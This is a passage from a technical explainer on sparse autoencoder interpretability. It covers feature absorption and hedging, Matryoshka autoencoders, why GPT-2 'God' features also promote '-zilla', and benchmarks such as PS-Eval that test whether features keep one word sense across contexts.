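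Absorption occurred in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates the problem, since it counts only cases in which the general feature is completely inactive and a single specific feature has most of the effect on the model's output. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for autoencoders, adds measures for partial absorption and for absorption shared among several features.

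Absorption affects features for meaning as well as those for first letters. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 features, one responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature no longer responded to "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own features. "God" is common enough that even a modest dictionary could give it a feature, in which case a general feature for religion would probably not respond to it.

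### Hedging

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different problem. Take the same vectors and suppose that 30% of tokens are (1, 0), 10% are (1, 1) and the rest are (0, 0). If the dictionary has only one feature, one would hope for a clean "religion" feature that points along (1, 0). Write its direction as (a, b), with a length of 1. Leaving out offsets and the sparsity penalty, the average squared error is:

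error = 0.3·(1 − a²) + 0.1·(2 − (a + b)²)

For (1, 0), this gives an error of 0.1. The lowest possible error is about 0.07, at (0.96, 0.29), so the best single feature is mostly religion with some of the deity mixed in. It rebuilds "church" as (0.92, 0.28), which adds a small deity component that isn't in the model's vector.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it in this example, because the feature is active on the same tokens whether or not it includes the deity. A strong enough penalty sometimes does prevent hedging when two concepts are correlated but each can also occur alone.

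The senses of "God" are more likely to be negatively correlated, since a passage that uses one usually doesn't use the other. In the researchers' experiment with two such concepts, the single feature came to represent one concept minus a little of the other. This happened because the autoencoder's offset adds an average amount of the second concept to every token, and the feature has to subtract some of it whenever the first concept is present. A "deity" feature in a small dictionary could therefore include a negative amount of the exclamation. Turning that feature up would also push the vector away from the exclamation, even if the model stored the two senses in perpendicular directions.

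To measure hedging in real models, the researchers added 64 features to a trained autoencoder and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If an old feature had included part of a concept that now had its own feature, that part should move out of the old feature. They measured how far the old directions shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions. In Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries of 4,096 features or fewer, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest size tested.

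| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Concepts affected | Those where one always implies the other | Any that are correlated |
| Which concepts have a feature | Both | Only one |
| Worse in | Larger dictionaries | Smaller dictionaries |

Every dictionary size therefore has a drawback. Both problems can also occur in the same dictionary, because one large enough to absorb common concepts may still lack features for rare ones.

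### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann and colleagues tried to get general and specific features from a single autoencoder. They named their design after Russian nesting dolls, because it contains several dictionaries, each of which includes all the smaller ones. Leaving out a term that keeps features from going dead, the loss is:

loss = the sum over the dictionary sizes m of ‖x − x̂_m‖²

Here x̂_m is the copy of x that the first m features produce alone. The main version keeps only the strongest activities, for example an average of 40 per token, instead of using a sparsity penalty.

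This penalizes absorption. In the religion example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "religion" feature. If that feature is active on "God", the smallest dictionary's copy is (1, 0) and its squared error is 1. If a "God" feature in a larger dictionary has absorbed that case, the smallest dictionary's copy is (0, 0) and its squared error is 2.

The researchers trained the design on Gemma 2 2B with five nested dictionaries of 2,048 to 65,536 features. They compared it with six other kinds of autoencoder, including BatchTopK, which limits activity in the same way but has no nesting. With 40 active features per token, the results were:

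| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate for first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variation in the model's vectors explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka version took about 50% longer to train. In the model trained on children's stories, it kept a feature for female names that covered "Lily" and also had a separate "Lily" feature. It also isolated concepts better. When the researchers disabled the features for one category, a classifier for that category got worse, while classifiers for other categories changed less than with the other autoencoders.

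Nested dictionaries have another drawback, which Chanin and colleagues identified in their work on hedging. The smallest one is a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. If its only feature had to rebuild both "church" and "God", the best direction would again be close to (0.96, 0.29). The researchers reduced the problem by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. Absorption subtracts some of the specific concept from the general feature's encoder and hedging adds some, so the right weight can make the two roughly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both the ordinary and the Matryoshka versions. One test of removing unwanted associations gave better results with higher weights, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also don't expect one set of weights to suit every concept.

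*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee the same useful features across training runs or sparsity levels. A split between two senses of "God" in one run might therefore be missing from the next.

### When an autoencoder can recover the model's concepts

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked when an autoencoder recovers a model's concepts exactly. They assumed that the model stores independent concepts x as W·x, with the crowded ones in opposite pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They also left out offsets and the sparsity penalty. If the dictionary has at least as many features as there are concepts, an autoencoder with the lowest possible loss gives these activities:

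f = ReLU(WᵀW·x)

Cui and colleagues proved that this recovers every concept in the limit of extreme sparsity, where two concepts almost never occur together. When concepts occur together more often, full recovery generally fails.

One of their examples has three concepts in two dimensions. The first has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along the second. If these are weather, the deity and the exclamation, a heartfelt curse about the rain might contain them at strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The model's vector is then (0.5, 1.0 − 0.8) = (0.5, 0.2). The autoencoder gives 0.5 for weather, 0.2 for the deity and 0 for the exclamation, so weather is now the strongest concept, although the deity was twice as strong in the input.

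A larger dictionary can't fix this. A passage with weather at 0.5, the deity at 0.2 and no exclamation would give the same vector, so the vector doesn't contain the information needed to tell the two passages apart. The limit here is the model's width. In the hedging example, by contrast, the model's vector contained both numbers, but the dictionary had too few features to represent them separately.

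The requirement that concepts be independent is also hard to meet. A mention of the deity almost always comes with religion, so the two concepts are active together even when both are rare. Absorption occurs under these conditions. Cui and colleagues suggest giving less weight to the coordinates that mix the most concepts, and report that this made features more interpretable, but they didn't design the method for concepts that imply one another.

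### Splitting without a boundary

Features can keep splitting even if the model has no boundary between the things they represent. Suppose the vectors for "God" all have length 5 and lie evenly along an arc of 60°, from solemn prayer at one end, through half-meant oaths, to pure exclamation at the other. If only one feature can be active per token, the best dictionary divides the arc into equal parts:

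| Features for "God" | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 0.14 |

Each doubling of the number of features cuts the error to about a quarter, so training rewards using as many features as the researcher allows. With two features, the boundary between them is at 30°, and with four the boundaries are at 15°, 30° and 45°, although nothing in the model changes at any of these angles.

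Something like this may happen with the days of the week. Leask and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues on GPT-2, in which a group of features together represented the weekday names as a circle. The natural unit may be the whole circle, which needs two dimensions, and a separate feature for each day would capture only part of it.

Bricken and colleagues' strongest evidence that splits are real is that the finer features predict different words, such as "dataset" and "quotient". But the two halves of the arc would also predict different words on average, since prayers and exclamations continue differently. The researchers also matched features between two models trained from different random starting weights. The median correlation between a feature's activity and that of its closest match was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. This suggests that features aren't accidents of one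 training run. However, the models had the same design and training text, and the dictionaries were the same size, so both dictionaries could have divided a continuous range in similar places.

A gap in the arc, with few vectors between the religious uses and the exclamations, would be better evidence for a boundary between the senses of "God". The split should also stay in the same place when researchers change the dictionary size or retrain the autoencoder. If it moves each time, it more likely reflects the number of features available.

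## Why does a feature for God also predict "-zilla"?

At the word "God", a model of any size hasn't yet read the next token, so it has to give some probability to "zilla". Alexander took this prediction as a sign that the small model lacked the capacity to keep the monster apart from the deity. The published data on God features don't rule out a lack of capacity, but they can be explained without it.

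### Where feature 2663 is active and what it predicts

Feature 2663 activated most strongly on a sentence from the ancient historian Josephus: "And he passed on to Sepphoris, as God sent a snow". Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that the other top examples he saw were also uses of "God". The neurons behind the feature look unrelated to God. An automatic summary of neuron 407, which contributes the most, mentions accented Latin letters and occasional HTML tags.

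The predictions come from a separate calculation. A feature's direction d is a pattern of neuron activity, and the MLP's output table B turns that pattern into a change to the activation vector. The product of this change with a token's output vector u_t is the token's logit weight:

logit weight of t = u_t·(B·d)

Ignoring normalisation, a feature with activation f adds f times this weight to the token's logit. Bricken and colleagues shift each feature's weights so that their median is zero, so a positive weight means the feature raises this token's logit more than a typical token's.

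The examples show where the feature is active, and the weights show which tokens it makes more likely to come next. Alexander found "-zilla" among the weights, but he gives no example of the feature responding to a passage about Godzilla.

Top examples leave out weaker activity. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in a small Pythia model that responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest examples were pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so someone who read only the top examples would have missed most of what the neuron responds to.

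A high logit weight also doesn't mean that a token is likely. Suppose "is" makes up 1% of all tokens and 5% of those that follow "God", while "zilla" makes up one in a million of all tokens and 0.5% of those that follow "God". After "God", the model has to make "is" about 5 times as likely as usual, which takes a logit increase of about 1.6, and "zilla" about 5,000 times as likely, which takes an increase of about 8.5. "Is" is still ten times as likely as "zilla". The top weights will therefore tend to belong to tokens that rarely occur anywhere else, which may be why "zilla" ranks beside "bless".

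### God features in GPT-2

GPT-2 is a better test of Alexander's guess because researchers have trained dictionaries of several sizes on it. Joseph Bloom trained a series on the vectors that enter layer 8 to study feature splitting, using the same method and text each time. OpenAI's dictionary uses the vectors that leave layer 8 and keeps only the strongest activations on each token.

| Feature | Dictionary | Tokens on which it is active | Some of its top ten predictions | Weight of "zilla" |
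|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1331 | Bloom, 3,072 features | 0.666% | frey, Almighty, father, Himself, bless | 0.91 or less |
| 11434 | Bloom, 24,576 features | 0.041% | frey, father, mother, forbid, bless, zilla | 0.93 |
| 16500 | Bloom, 24,576 features | 0.354% | line break, end of text, Also | 0.69 or less |
| 7221 | Bloom, 24,576 features | 0.136% | Almighty, holiest, worshipped, bless | 0.68 or less |
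| 4375 | OpenAI, 32,768 features | 0.235% | frey, father, mother, win, zilla, Almighty | 0.90 |

Many of these predictions complete a longer word that starts with "God". The token "frey" makes Godfrey and "win" makes Godwin. "Speed" and "olphin", which are also on the lists, make Godspeed and the surname Godolphin. The catalogue gives the top ten tokens for each feature, so a token missing from the list can't have a higher weight than the tenth.

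Features 1331 and 11434 give the fairest comparison because their dictionaries differ mainly in size. For feature 1331, Neuronpedia lists religious words such as "Almighty" and "Himself" alongside the word endings. For feature 11434, from a dictionary eight times as large, it lists "forbid" and "bless" alongside "father", "win" and "zilla". So one feature in the larger dictionary still promotes both the religious phrases and the monster's name. The larger dictionary didn't necessarily strengthen the link to "zilla", since the token's weight in the smaller one could be as high as 0.91.

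Another feature in the larger dictionary, 16500, seems to predict the end of a sentence or passage. Its top predictions are line breaks, the end of the text, and words that open a new sentence, such as "Also" and "Additionally". Although its automatic label on Neuronpedia is "religious references or spiritual themes", it does not appear to be the religious half of a split between the deity and the monster.

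Feature 7221 is more clearly religious. Neuronpedia lists "Almighty", "holiest", "worshipped", "Apostle" and "Savior" among its top predictions, and no name endings. Feature 1331 is active on about one token in 150, and its label covers both religious references and mentions of God. Feature 11434 is active on only about one in 2,400. "Almighty" has a weight of 1.23 for feature 1331, 0.91 for feature 7221 and at most 0.93 for feature 11434. The small dictionary may have combined religion as a topic with "God" as a word, and the larger one may have given each its own feature, which would be a different kind of split from the one Alexander expected. Confirming this would require the texts on which these features are active, not just the weights.

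OpenAI's feature 4375 promotes "zilla" and "Almighty" almost equally, with weights of 0.90 and 0.87 on Neuronpedia. Its dictionary is the largest of the three, but it also differs in method and in which of the model's activations it uses, so we can't infer much about the effect of size from this comparison.

The words a God feature promotes can change completely depending on the layer. At GPT-2's input, a God feature on Neuronpedia promotes "God", "god", "Jesus" and "Lord". These words are similar to "God" rather than likely to follow it, because the vector at that point holds little more than the token itself. After the first layer of Google's Gemma-2B, a deity feature on Neuronpedia similarly promotes "gods" and the French "dieu".

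A dictionary of 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B also has a deity feature, but its weights are tiny. On Neuronpedia, "gods" has a weight of 0.08, only slightly above the 0.06 for "secure". With weights this small, the absence of "zilla" from the feature's list of predicted tokens is not evidence that a bigger model or dictionary separates "God" from "-zilla".

Even at layer 8, the weights are only a rough guide because GPT-2 has several later layers that can still change the prediction. In Anthropic's one-layer model, by contrast, the MLP's output leads almost directly to the logits.

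### Predicting an unfinished word

Training penalises a language model by −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation follows the same earlier words. Suppose 2% of texts that open with "God" continue with "zilla". Compare a model that assigns "zilla" 2% with one that treats "God" almost entirely as the deity and assigns "zilla" only 0.01%. The second model's penalty is log(200), or about 5.3, higher on the texts that continue with "zilla" and about 0.02 lower on the other 98%. Its average penalty is therefore about 0.09 higher.

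A model can use the same God feature in different contexts and still predict the next token well, because earlier words often narrow the options. After "In the beginning, God", the next token is likely to be "created". After "The Tokyo monster God", it is likely to be "zilla". Suppose the God feature adds 3 to the logits of both tokens, while the biblical opening adds 4 to "created" and the Tokyo opening adds 4 to "zilla". If these are the only two options, the model gives the right one 98% of the probability in each sentence, even though the God feature promotes both equally.

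Anthropic's small model contains a close parallel. Its vocabulary splits many non-Latin characters into two tokens, and most Hebrew characters share the same first token. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on this first token and predicts the tokens that can complete a Hebrew character. This is not evidence that the model confuses Hebrew letters. For Arabic, one feature is active on the first token of a split character, while the main Arabic-script feature is typically active only on the last. Feature 2663 could likewise represent the start of several possible words and phrases, with other features taking over at the next token.

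A feature might also promote "zilla" because it helps the model finish a word it has already selected. Feucht and colleagues describe earlier evidence of neurons in late layers that do this. Such a neuron might be active on "st" and promote "rag", on the way to "straggler". A feature that promotes "zilla" after "The Tokyo monster God" could be doing the same. Its logit weight for "zilla" would look the same if the model were instead allowing for several continuations.

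The model could still be short of capacity. A model with enough capacity could represent "God" differently from the start in a sentence about Tokyo and monsters. Even the one-layer model could do this in principle, because its attention runs before its MLP. If its vectors at "God" were the same in kaiju reviews and in scripture, that would suggest a real limitation, but we can't tell whether they are from the list of top predictions.

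### How the next token completes the word

Once the model reads "zilla", it can combine it with "God". Feucht and colleagues make the same point about the token "Space", which could begin "Space Needle", "Space Jam" or "Space Station". The model can't retrieve facts about Seattle until it has read "Needle", unless the context has already identified the name. With a distinctive beginning such as "The Eiff", it may predict the rest before the name is complete.

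In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the vectors inside Llama2-7B distinguish real words from nonwords. They used 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and an equal number of nonwords made by shuffling the tokens. A simple classifier was 89% accurate using the vector at the last token. At the second-to-last token of longer words, it was only 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The vector partway through a word therefore contains little information about whether a real word is forming.

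To check whether the last token's vector represents the whole word, researchers inserted it into a prompt that asked the model to repeat a word twice. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the original word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's vector produced the original word. A large model would probably succeed with "Godzilla" because it is a common name, but these figures don't guarantee that.

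Kaplan and colleagues also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for MLP outputs that matched the whole word. They could recover the word from the vectors 85% of the time, but only 18% of the time after they removed the matching outputs, which came from about 5% of the layers. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little effect.

The assembled word also affected the model's answers. With country names split in two, the model gave the correct capital 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 74% when the researchers removed random outputs and to 41% when they removed those matching the country's name.

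Neurons that also respond to other phrases can together recognise a particular combination of words. Gurnee and colleagues studied 21 compounds, such as "social security", whose words mean something different together than apart. They found early-layer neurons that responded to a compound but mostly not to either of its words in other pairs. Each neuron also responded to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. For example, if each of the three has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on its own separate set of other phrases, the total is 3 on "social security" and 2 on any of the others. Polysemantic neurons could identify "God" followed by "zilla" in the same way, without responding to "God bless".

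In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) separated the roles of attention and the MLP. They split words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token into two pieces. Near the final layer, they compared the vector at the second piece with the vector for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor", split into "po" and "or", but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

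They then copied parts of a successful run into a failed one and measured how much closer this brought the result to the successful word. The largest effects came in layer 1, the model's second layer, since the numbering starts at zero:

| What the two words share | Example | Gap closed by copying attention's output | Gap closed by copying the MLP's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last piece | po·or, err·or | 53% | Less than 28% |
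| First piece | fo·lder, fo·od | 1% | 53% |

When two words share their last piece, the information that distinguishes them has to come from the first piece, and attention carries it. When they share their first piece, attention brings almost the same information for both, and the MLP combines it with each word's own last piece. Copying attention's output had a much smaller effect on ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat", closing only about 6% of the gap.

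Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in twelve models. They also argue that the MLP doesn't look up a stored word, because the result improved smoothly rather than in a sudden step as they scaled the MLP's output up from zero. This is weak evidence, since scaling a looked-up vector could also produce a smooth change.

Models can fail to combine tokens into a word. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word such as "draft" or "diet". They couldn't test names that a vocabulary always splits, because their method needs a single-token version for comparison, so it is still unclear whether "Godzilla" follows the same pattern in models that split it.

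The process may also take longer in GPT-2. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens usually needed one to five layers to close most of the gap, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. GPT-2 uses learned absolute positions, so it might not have finished combining the tokens of "Godzilla" by layer 8, where the dictionaries are applied. However, Busigin and Pinter tested no model as narrow as this version of GPT-2.

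### Is the feature still active after "zilla"?

A direct test of Alexander's guess would follow the God feature through a text such as "Godzilla flattened half of Tokyo. The monster then turned north." The two explanations predict different activity once the name is complete:

| Token | The feature represents an unfinished "God" | The feature blends the deity and the monster |
|---|---|---|
| God | Active | Active |
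| zilla | Inactive | Active |
| monster | Inactive | Active |

Both explanations predict activity at "God", which is where feature 2663's published examples come from. Activity at "monster" would be the strongest evidence of blending, provided the feature was inactive on monsters in texts that never mention Godzilla. Activity at "zilla" alone could mean that attention had copied some information about the previous token. Feucht and colleagues found that this information fades in the early layers, so a copy probably wouldn't last long, but the test should still include "Godfrey" as a comparison. If the feature were equally active at "frey", it would probably be tracking the preceding letters and not the monster.

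The researcher would first need to check how the model's tokenizer splits "Godzilla". Gurnee and colleagues point out that Pythia's tokenizer encodes "Harvard" as one token after a space but as "Har" and "vard" otherwise. If a model has a single token for "Godzilla" after a space, the problem of the unfinished word arises only for other spellings.

A second mention of "Godzilla" would also be informative, because the earlier text would already contain plenty about the monster. If the God feature were as active there as in a prayer, its activation would not reflect that context, even though it was available to the model. Comparing the full activation vectors could then show whether the model had failed to separate the two uses or the dictionary had merged them.

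No study appears to have published these measurements, either for feature 2663 or for the GPT-2 features.

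## How do researchers test whether a feature keeps one meaning across contexts?

People usually decide what a feature means by reading the texts on which it is most active. This can hide two kinds of error, because a feature can be active on the wrong sense or inactive on the right one. Imagine testing three features on 100 prayers and 100 exclamations that contain "God":

| Feature | Prayers on which it is active | Exclamations on which it is active |
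|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 |
| B | 100, strongly | 80, weakly |
| C | 60 | 0 |

The 20 strongest examples would be prayers in all three cases, so a reader would probably label all three "the deity". The label is accurate only for A. B activates too weakly on exclamations for them to reach the top 20, and the 40 prayers that C misses can't appear on a list of texts that activate it.

### Labels that depend on the dataset

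A top-20 list also depends on which texts the researcher searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), by Bolukbasi and colleagues, describes BERT neurons that seem to encode one simple concept but encode something more complex. Directions that combine several neurons can mislead in the same way.

An ordinary dataset covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. Suppose a neuron responds to "God" in any use. Its top examples would be prayers in a collection of scripture, exclamations in chat logs and monster films in a set of reviews. Someone who saw only one of these lists could confidently mislabel the neuron. Researchers can catch this mistake with little effort by searching several very different datasets.

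Another response is to stop assuming that each unit has a single meaning. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that writes several descriptions of each unit and checks each one against the unit's activity. For one unit in the MLP of GPT-2 XL, the descriptions cover quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. PRISM also measures how similar the descriptions are and treats low similarity as a sign of polysemanticity.

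This score could miss a feature that blends two senses of "God". Because "God in prayers" and "God in exclamations" are similar descriptions, a feature that responded to both might look more monosemantic than one that responded to prayers and tax forms. A more direct test keeps the word the same and changes only its sense.

### PS-Eval

Minegishi and colleagues built such a test, called PS-Eval, from a 2019 dataset named Word-in-Context. Each item has two sentences that share a word and a label marking whether the word has the same sense in both. They kept only words that GPT-2 reads as a single token, leaving 1,112 pairs, half with the same sense and half with different senses.

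The test repeats the word being tested after each sentence. *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, a slide about the test by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, shows a sentence about space followed by "The space means". The repetition helps when the cue to the word's meaning comes after the word, as in "The space between his teeth". A left-to-right model hasn't read "teeth" when it processes the first "space", but it has by the second. The final "means" can't affect the vector at the repeated word, because it comes later.

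The format suits nouns best because it puts "The" before the repeated word. One of the test words, "save", is used as a verb, but "The save" suggests a goalkeeper's save. "The God" would likewise be an odd continuation of "God, do we have to listen to this nonsense?", since "the" rules out an exclamation. A version of the test for the senses of "God" would need a more neutral way to repeat the word.

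For each sentence, the researchers find the feature that is most active on the word, and then check whether it is the same feature in both sentences of a pair. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | True positive | False positive |
| Different top features | False negative | True negative |

Three of their sentences about "space" show how this works. The activities below are invented:

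| Sentence | Spaceflight feature | Gap feature | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether. | 5 | 0 | Spaceflight |
| The space between his teeth. | 0 | 4 | Gap |
| They stopped at an open space in the jungle. | 0 | 3 | Gap |

The astronaut and teeth sentences are a true negative because the dataset labels their senses as different and their top features differ. The teeth and jungle sentences are a true positive because the dataset labels their senses as the same and they share a top feature. If the dictionary had a separate feature for open land that was most active on the jungle sentence, the second pair would become a false negative.

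Several scores come from counting these outcomes:

- recall is the share of same-sense pairs with the same top feature;
- specificity is the share of different-sense pairs with different top features;
- precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that do have the same sense;
- accuracy is the share of all pairs that are true positives or true negatives;
- F1 = 2·precision·recall/(precision + recall).

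Minegishi and colleagues tested one of Joseph Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2, taken from layer 4. It had a recall of 0.94 and a specificity of 0.38. With 556 pairs of each kind, that works out as follows:

| | Same sense | Different senses |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | about 523 | about 345 |
| Different top features | about 33 | about 211 |

Its accuracy was therefore 66%. The same feature was the most active in both contexts for 62% of the pairs whose senses differed. Published dictionaries for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B had accuracies of 51% and 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Gemma is a much better language model than GPT-2, so a more capable model doesn't always yield a dictionary that scores well on this test.

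### Size and activation function

Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own dictionaries on GPT-2, whose activation vectors have 768 dimensions. Accuracy rose with dictionary size:

| Number of features | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 768 | 60.1% | 49.8% |
| 16 × 768 | 63.3% | 62.0% |
| 32 × 768 | 65.9% | 63.7% |
| 64 × 768 | 66.7% | 65.5% |
| 128 × 768 | 65.8% | 66.9% |

They conclude that accuracy levels off at about 64 times the model's width, or 49,152 features. That holds for layer 4, but accuracy at layer 6 was still rising at the largest size. The last two rows also differ by about as much as the sampling error for 1,112 pairs, roughly 1.4 percentage points. The safer conclusion is that each doubling helps less than the one before.

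By default, the researchers trained these dictionaries on sentences from Word-in-Context. Dictionaries trained on general text had higher recall but lower precision, so a larger share of the pairs that shared a top feature had different senses. Most published dictionaries are trained on general text, so they probably blend senses more than the table shows.

The researchers also compared ways of deciding which features are active. Besides ReLU, they tried JumpReLU, which keeps only values above a threshold, and TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest values. Engineers introduced JumpReLU and TopK because both rebuild the model's vectors more accurately than ReLU does for a given number of active features. On PS-Eval, however, ReLU had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK.

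But F1 is a poor guide here. A useless dictionary in which one feature was always the most active would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667. The published recall and F1 for layer 4 make it possible to work out the accuracy as well:

| Method | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.90 | 0.762 | 72% |
| JumpReLU, starting threshold 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 50% |
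| TopK, 384 features | 0.62 | 0.655 | 67% |
| One feature always on top | 1.00 | 0.667 | 50% |

JumpReLU narrowly beats TopK on F1, but TopK is clearly more accurate, and JumpReLU's accuracy is no better than the useless dictionary's. ReLU's lead over TopK is less certain than it looks in the table, because the comparison of sizes gives an accuracy of only 66% for what appears to be the same ReLU setting.

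The three methods also differed in sparsity. On average, TopK left 383 features active per token, ReLU left 531, and this version of JumpReLU left 729, all far more than the 40 in Bussmann and colleagues' main comparison. The ranking might change if all three methods left only a few dozen features active, as many published dictionaries do.

### Why a random autoencoder has the best specificity

Suppose an autoencoder chose its top feature at random from 24,576. Two sentences would share a top feature only once in 24,576 pairs, so almost certainly none of the 556 different-sense pairs would share one, and specificity would be close to 100%. But the same-sense pairs would rarely share one either, so recall would be close to zero and accuracy would be 50%. Minegishi and colleagues therefore warn against relying on specificity alone.

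The warning applies to two of their findings. Specificity improves from about layer 6 onwards, and they conclude that GPT-2 separates senses gradually as its layers process the text. Within layer 4, a dictionary trained on attention output had higher specificity than one trained on MLP output or on the whole activation vector. They take this as a sign that attention helps to distinguish senses.

Both conclusions are plausible, since attention has to carry information from the cue to the word. But the attention dictionary also had a lower F1 than the other two. Attention brings in information from the rest of the sentence, so the dictionary's top feature may change with the surrounding words even if the sense stays the same. In the deeper layers, the autoencoders had larger reconstruction errors and more active features, which could also make the top feature less stable. Higher specificity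 shows that a layer separates senses better only if recall doesn't fall by a similar amount.

### What the top feature leaves out

The most active feature may have nothing to do with the sense, as Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge. In the "space" example, suppose the dictionary also had a feature for the word itself, with an activity of 6 in every sentence. It would be the top feature in the sentences about both astronauts and teeth, turning a true negative into a false positive even though the spaceflight and gap features would still separate the two senses.

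Ait Hou and Hwa found that a word in GPT-2 typically activates many features, only some of which ignore its sense, so the most active feature can miss a distinction that others capture. PS-Eval tests whether the most active feature identifies the sense. This is a stricter requirement than whether the features identify it together, which a probe trained on all of them would test.

Minegishi and colleagues compared the full lists of feature activities for pairs in which a word has different senses. The cosine distances between these lists were larger than those between the original activation vectors, and the researchers concluded that the features separate senses better. This conclusion needs a comparison with same-sense pairs, because two short lists of active features can differ for many reasons. A small distance between the original vectors also doesn't show that the model separates the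 senses poorly, as the two-neuron example illustrates.

The researchers also looked at which next tokens the top features promote. For outer space, these include "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". For the gap between teeth, they include "occupied", "vacated" and "Layout", but "shuttle" appears there too.

The example of "ball" is less convincing. In a sentence about a dance, the top feature promotes "oons", "istics" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues connect "park" with a social gathering, but it more likely completes "ballpark", as the other two complete "balloons" and "ballistics". None of these words relates to dancing. The feature resembles the GPT-2 God features that promote "frey" and "zilla", and may represent only the start of several words.

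### Measuring how far activities overlap

PS-Eval records only which feature is strongest. A feature that is active on two senses could still distinguish them if it were always strong on one and weak on the other. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, take this into account by comparing the whole range of a feature's activities on each category of text. For k categories, their score is:

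JSD = H(M) − (H(f₁) + H(f₂) + … + H(f_k))/k

D = √(JSD / log₂ k)

f₁ is the distribution of the feature's activity on the first category, and M is the average of all k distributions. H is entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable a value is. JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence. D ranges from 0, when the feature's activity has the same distribution in every category, to 1, when the distributions never overlap.

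Suppose a feature can only be on or off, and it is on for 90% of prayers and 10% of exclamations. If the two categories are weighted equally, it is on half the time overall, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. Within each category, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) is the difference, 0.53 bits, and D is its square root, about 0.73. If the feature were on for 60% of prayers and 40% of exclamations, D would be only 0.17.

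The researchers applied this to Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, with five datasets. They averaged D over all the coordinates of the model's activation vector, then over all the features of an autoencoder. These are the results for Gemma:

| Categories | Model's own coordinates | About 16,000 features | About 65,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| 4 news topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
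| 6 emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| 14 DBpedia classes | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| 7 kinds of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

The features separate the categories better than the model's own coordinates do, and the larger dictionary does better than the smaller one, but considerable overlap remains. Fereidouni and colleagues listed the 80 most active units for each of four parts of speech. About 38% of the model's coordinates on these lists appeared on all four, compared with about 18% of the features in the smaller dictionary.

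Some of the increase in D may come from how the researchers calculate it. A unit scores 1 if all its activity comes from one category, so a feature that is active on only one example automatically scores 1. Larger dictionaries contain more rare features, so unless the calculation excludes them, the average would rise even if common features separated the categories no better.

The categories are also much easier to tell apart than word senses. Sports and business articles differ in most of their vocabulary, so a feature for "goalkeeper" would score well without resolving any ambiguity. Applying the score to "God" would mean comparing a feature's activity on the word in different senses, using similar kinds of text for each.

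The researchers then used the distributions to suppress one category. Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities, estimates the probability that an activity came from the target category and reduces the activity by that fraction. If an activity of 5 is three times as common in sports articles as in all the other categories combined, the estimate is 0.75, and the method reduces the activity to 5·(1 − 0.75) = 1.25. It leaves very unusual activities unchanged because the estimates for them are unreliable.

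They scored the result by subtracting the average loss of accuracy on the other categories from the loss on the target. For news topics, the difference was 35 percentage points with the model's own coordinates and 60 with the larger dictionary. Perplexity rose by 0.39 and 0.23 respectively, so using features also harmed the model's predictions less.

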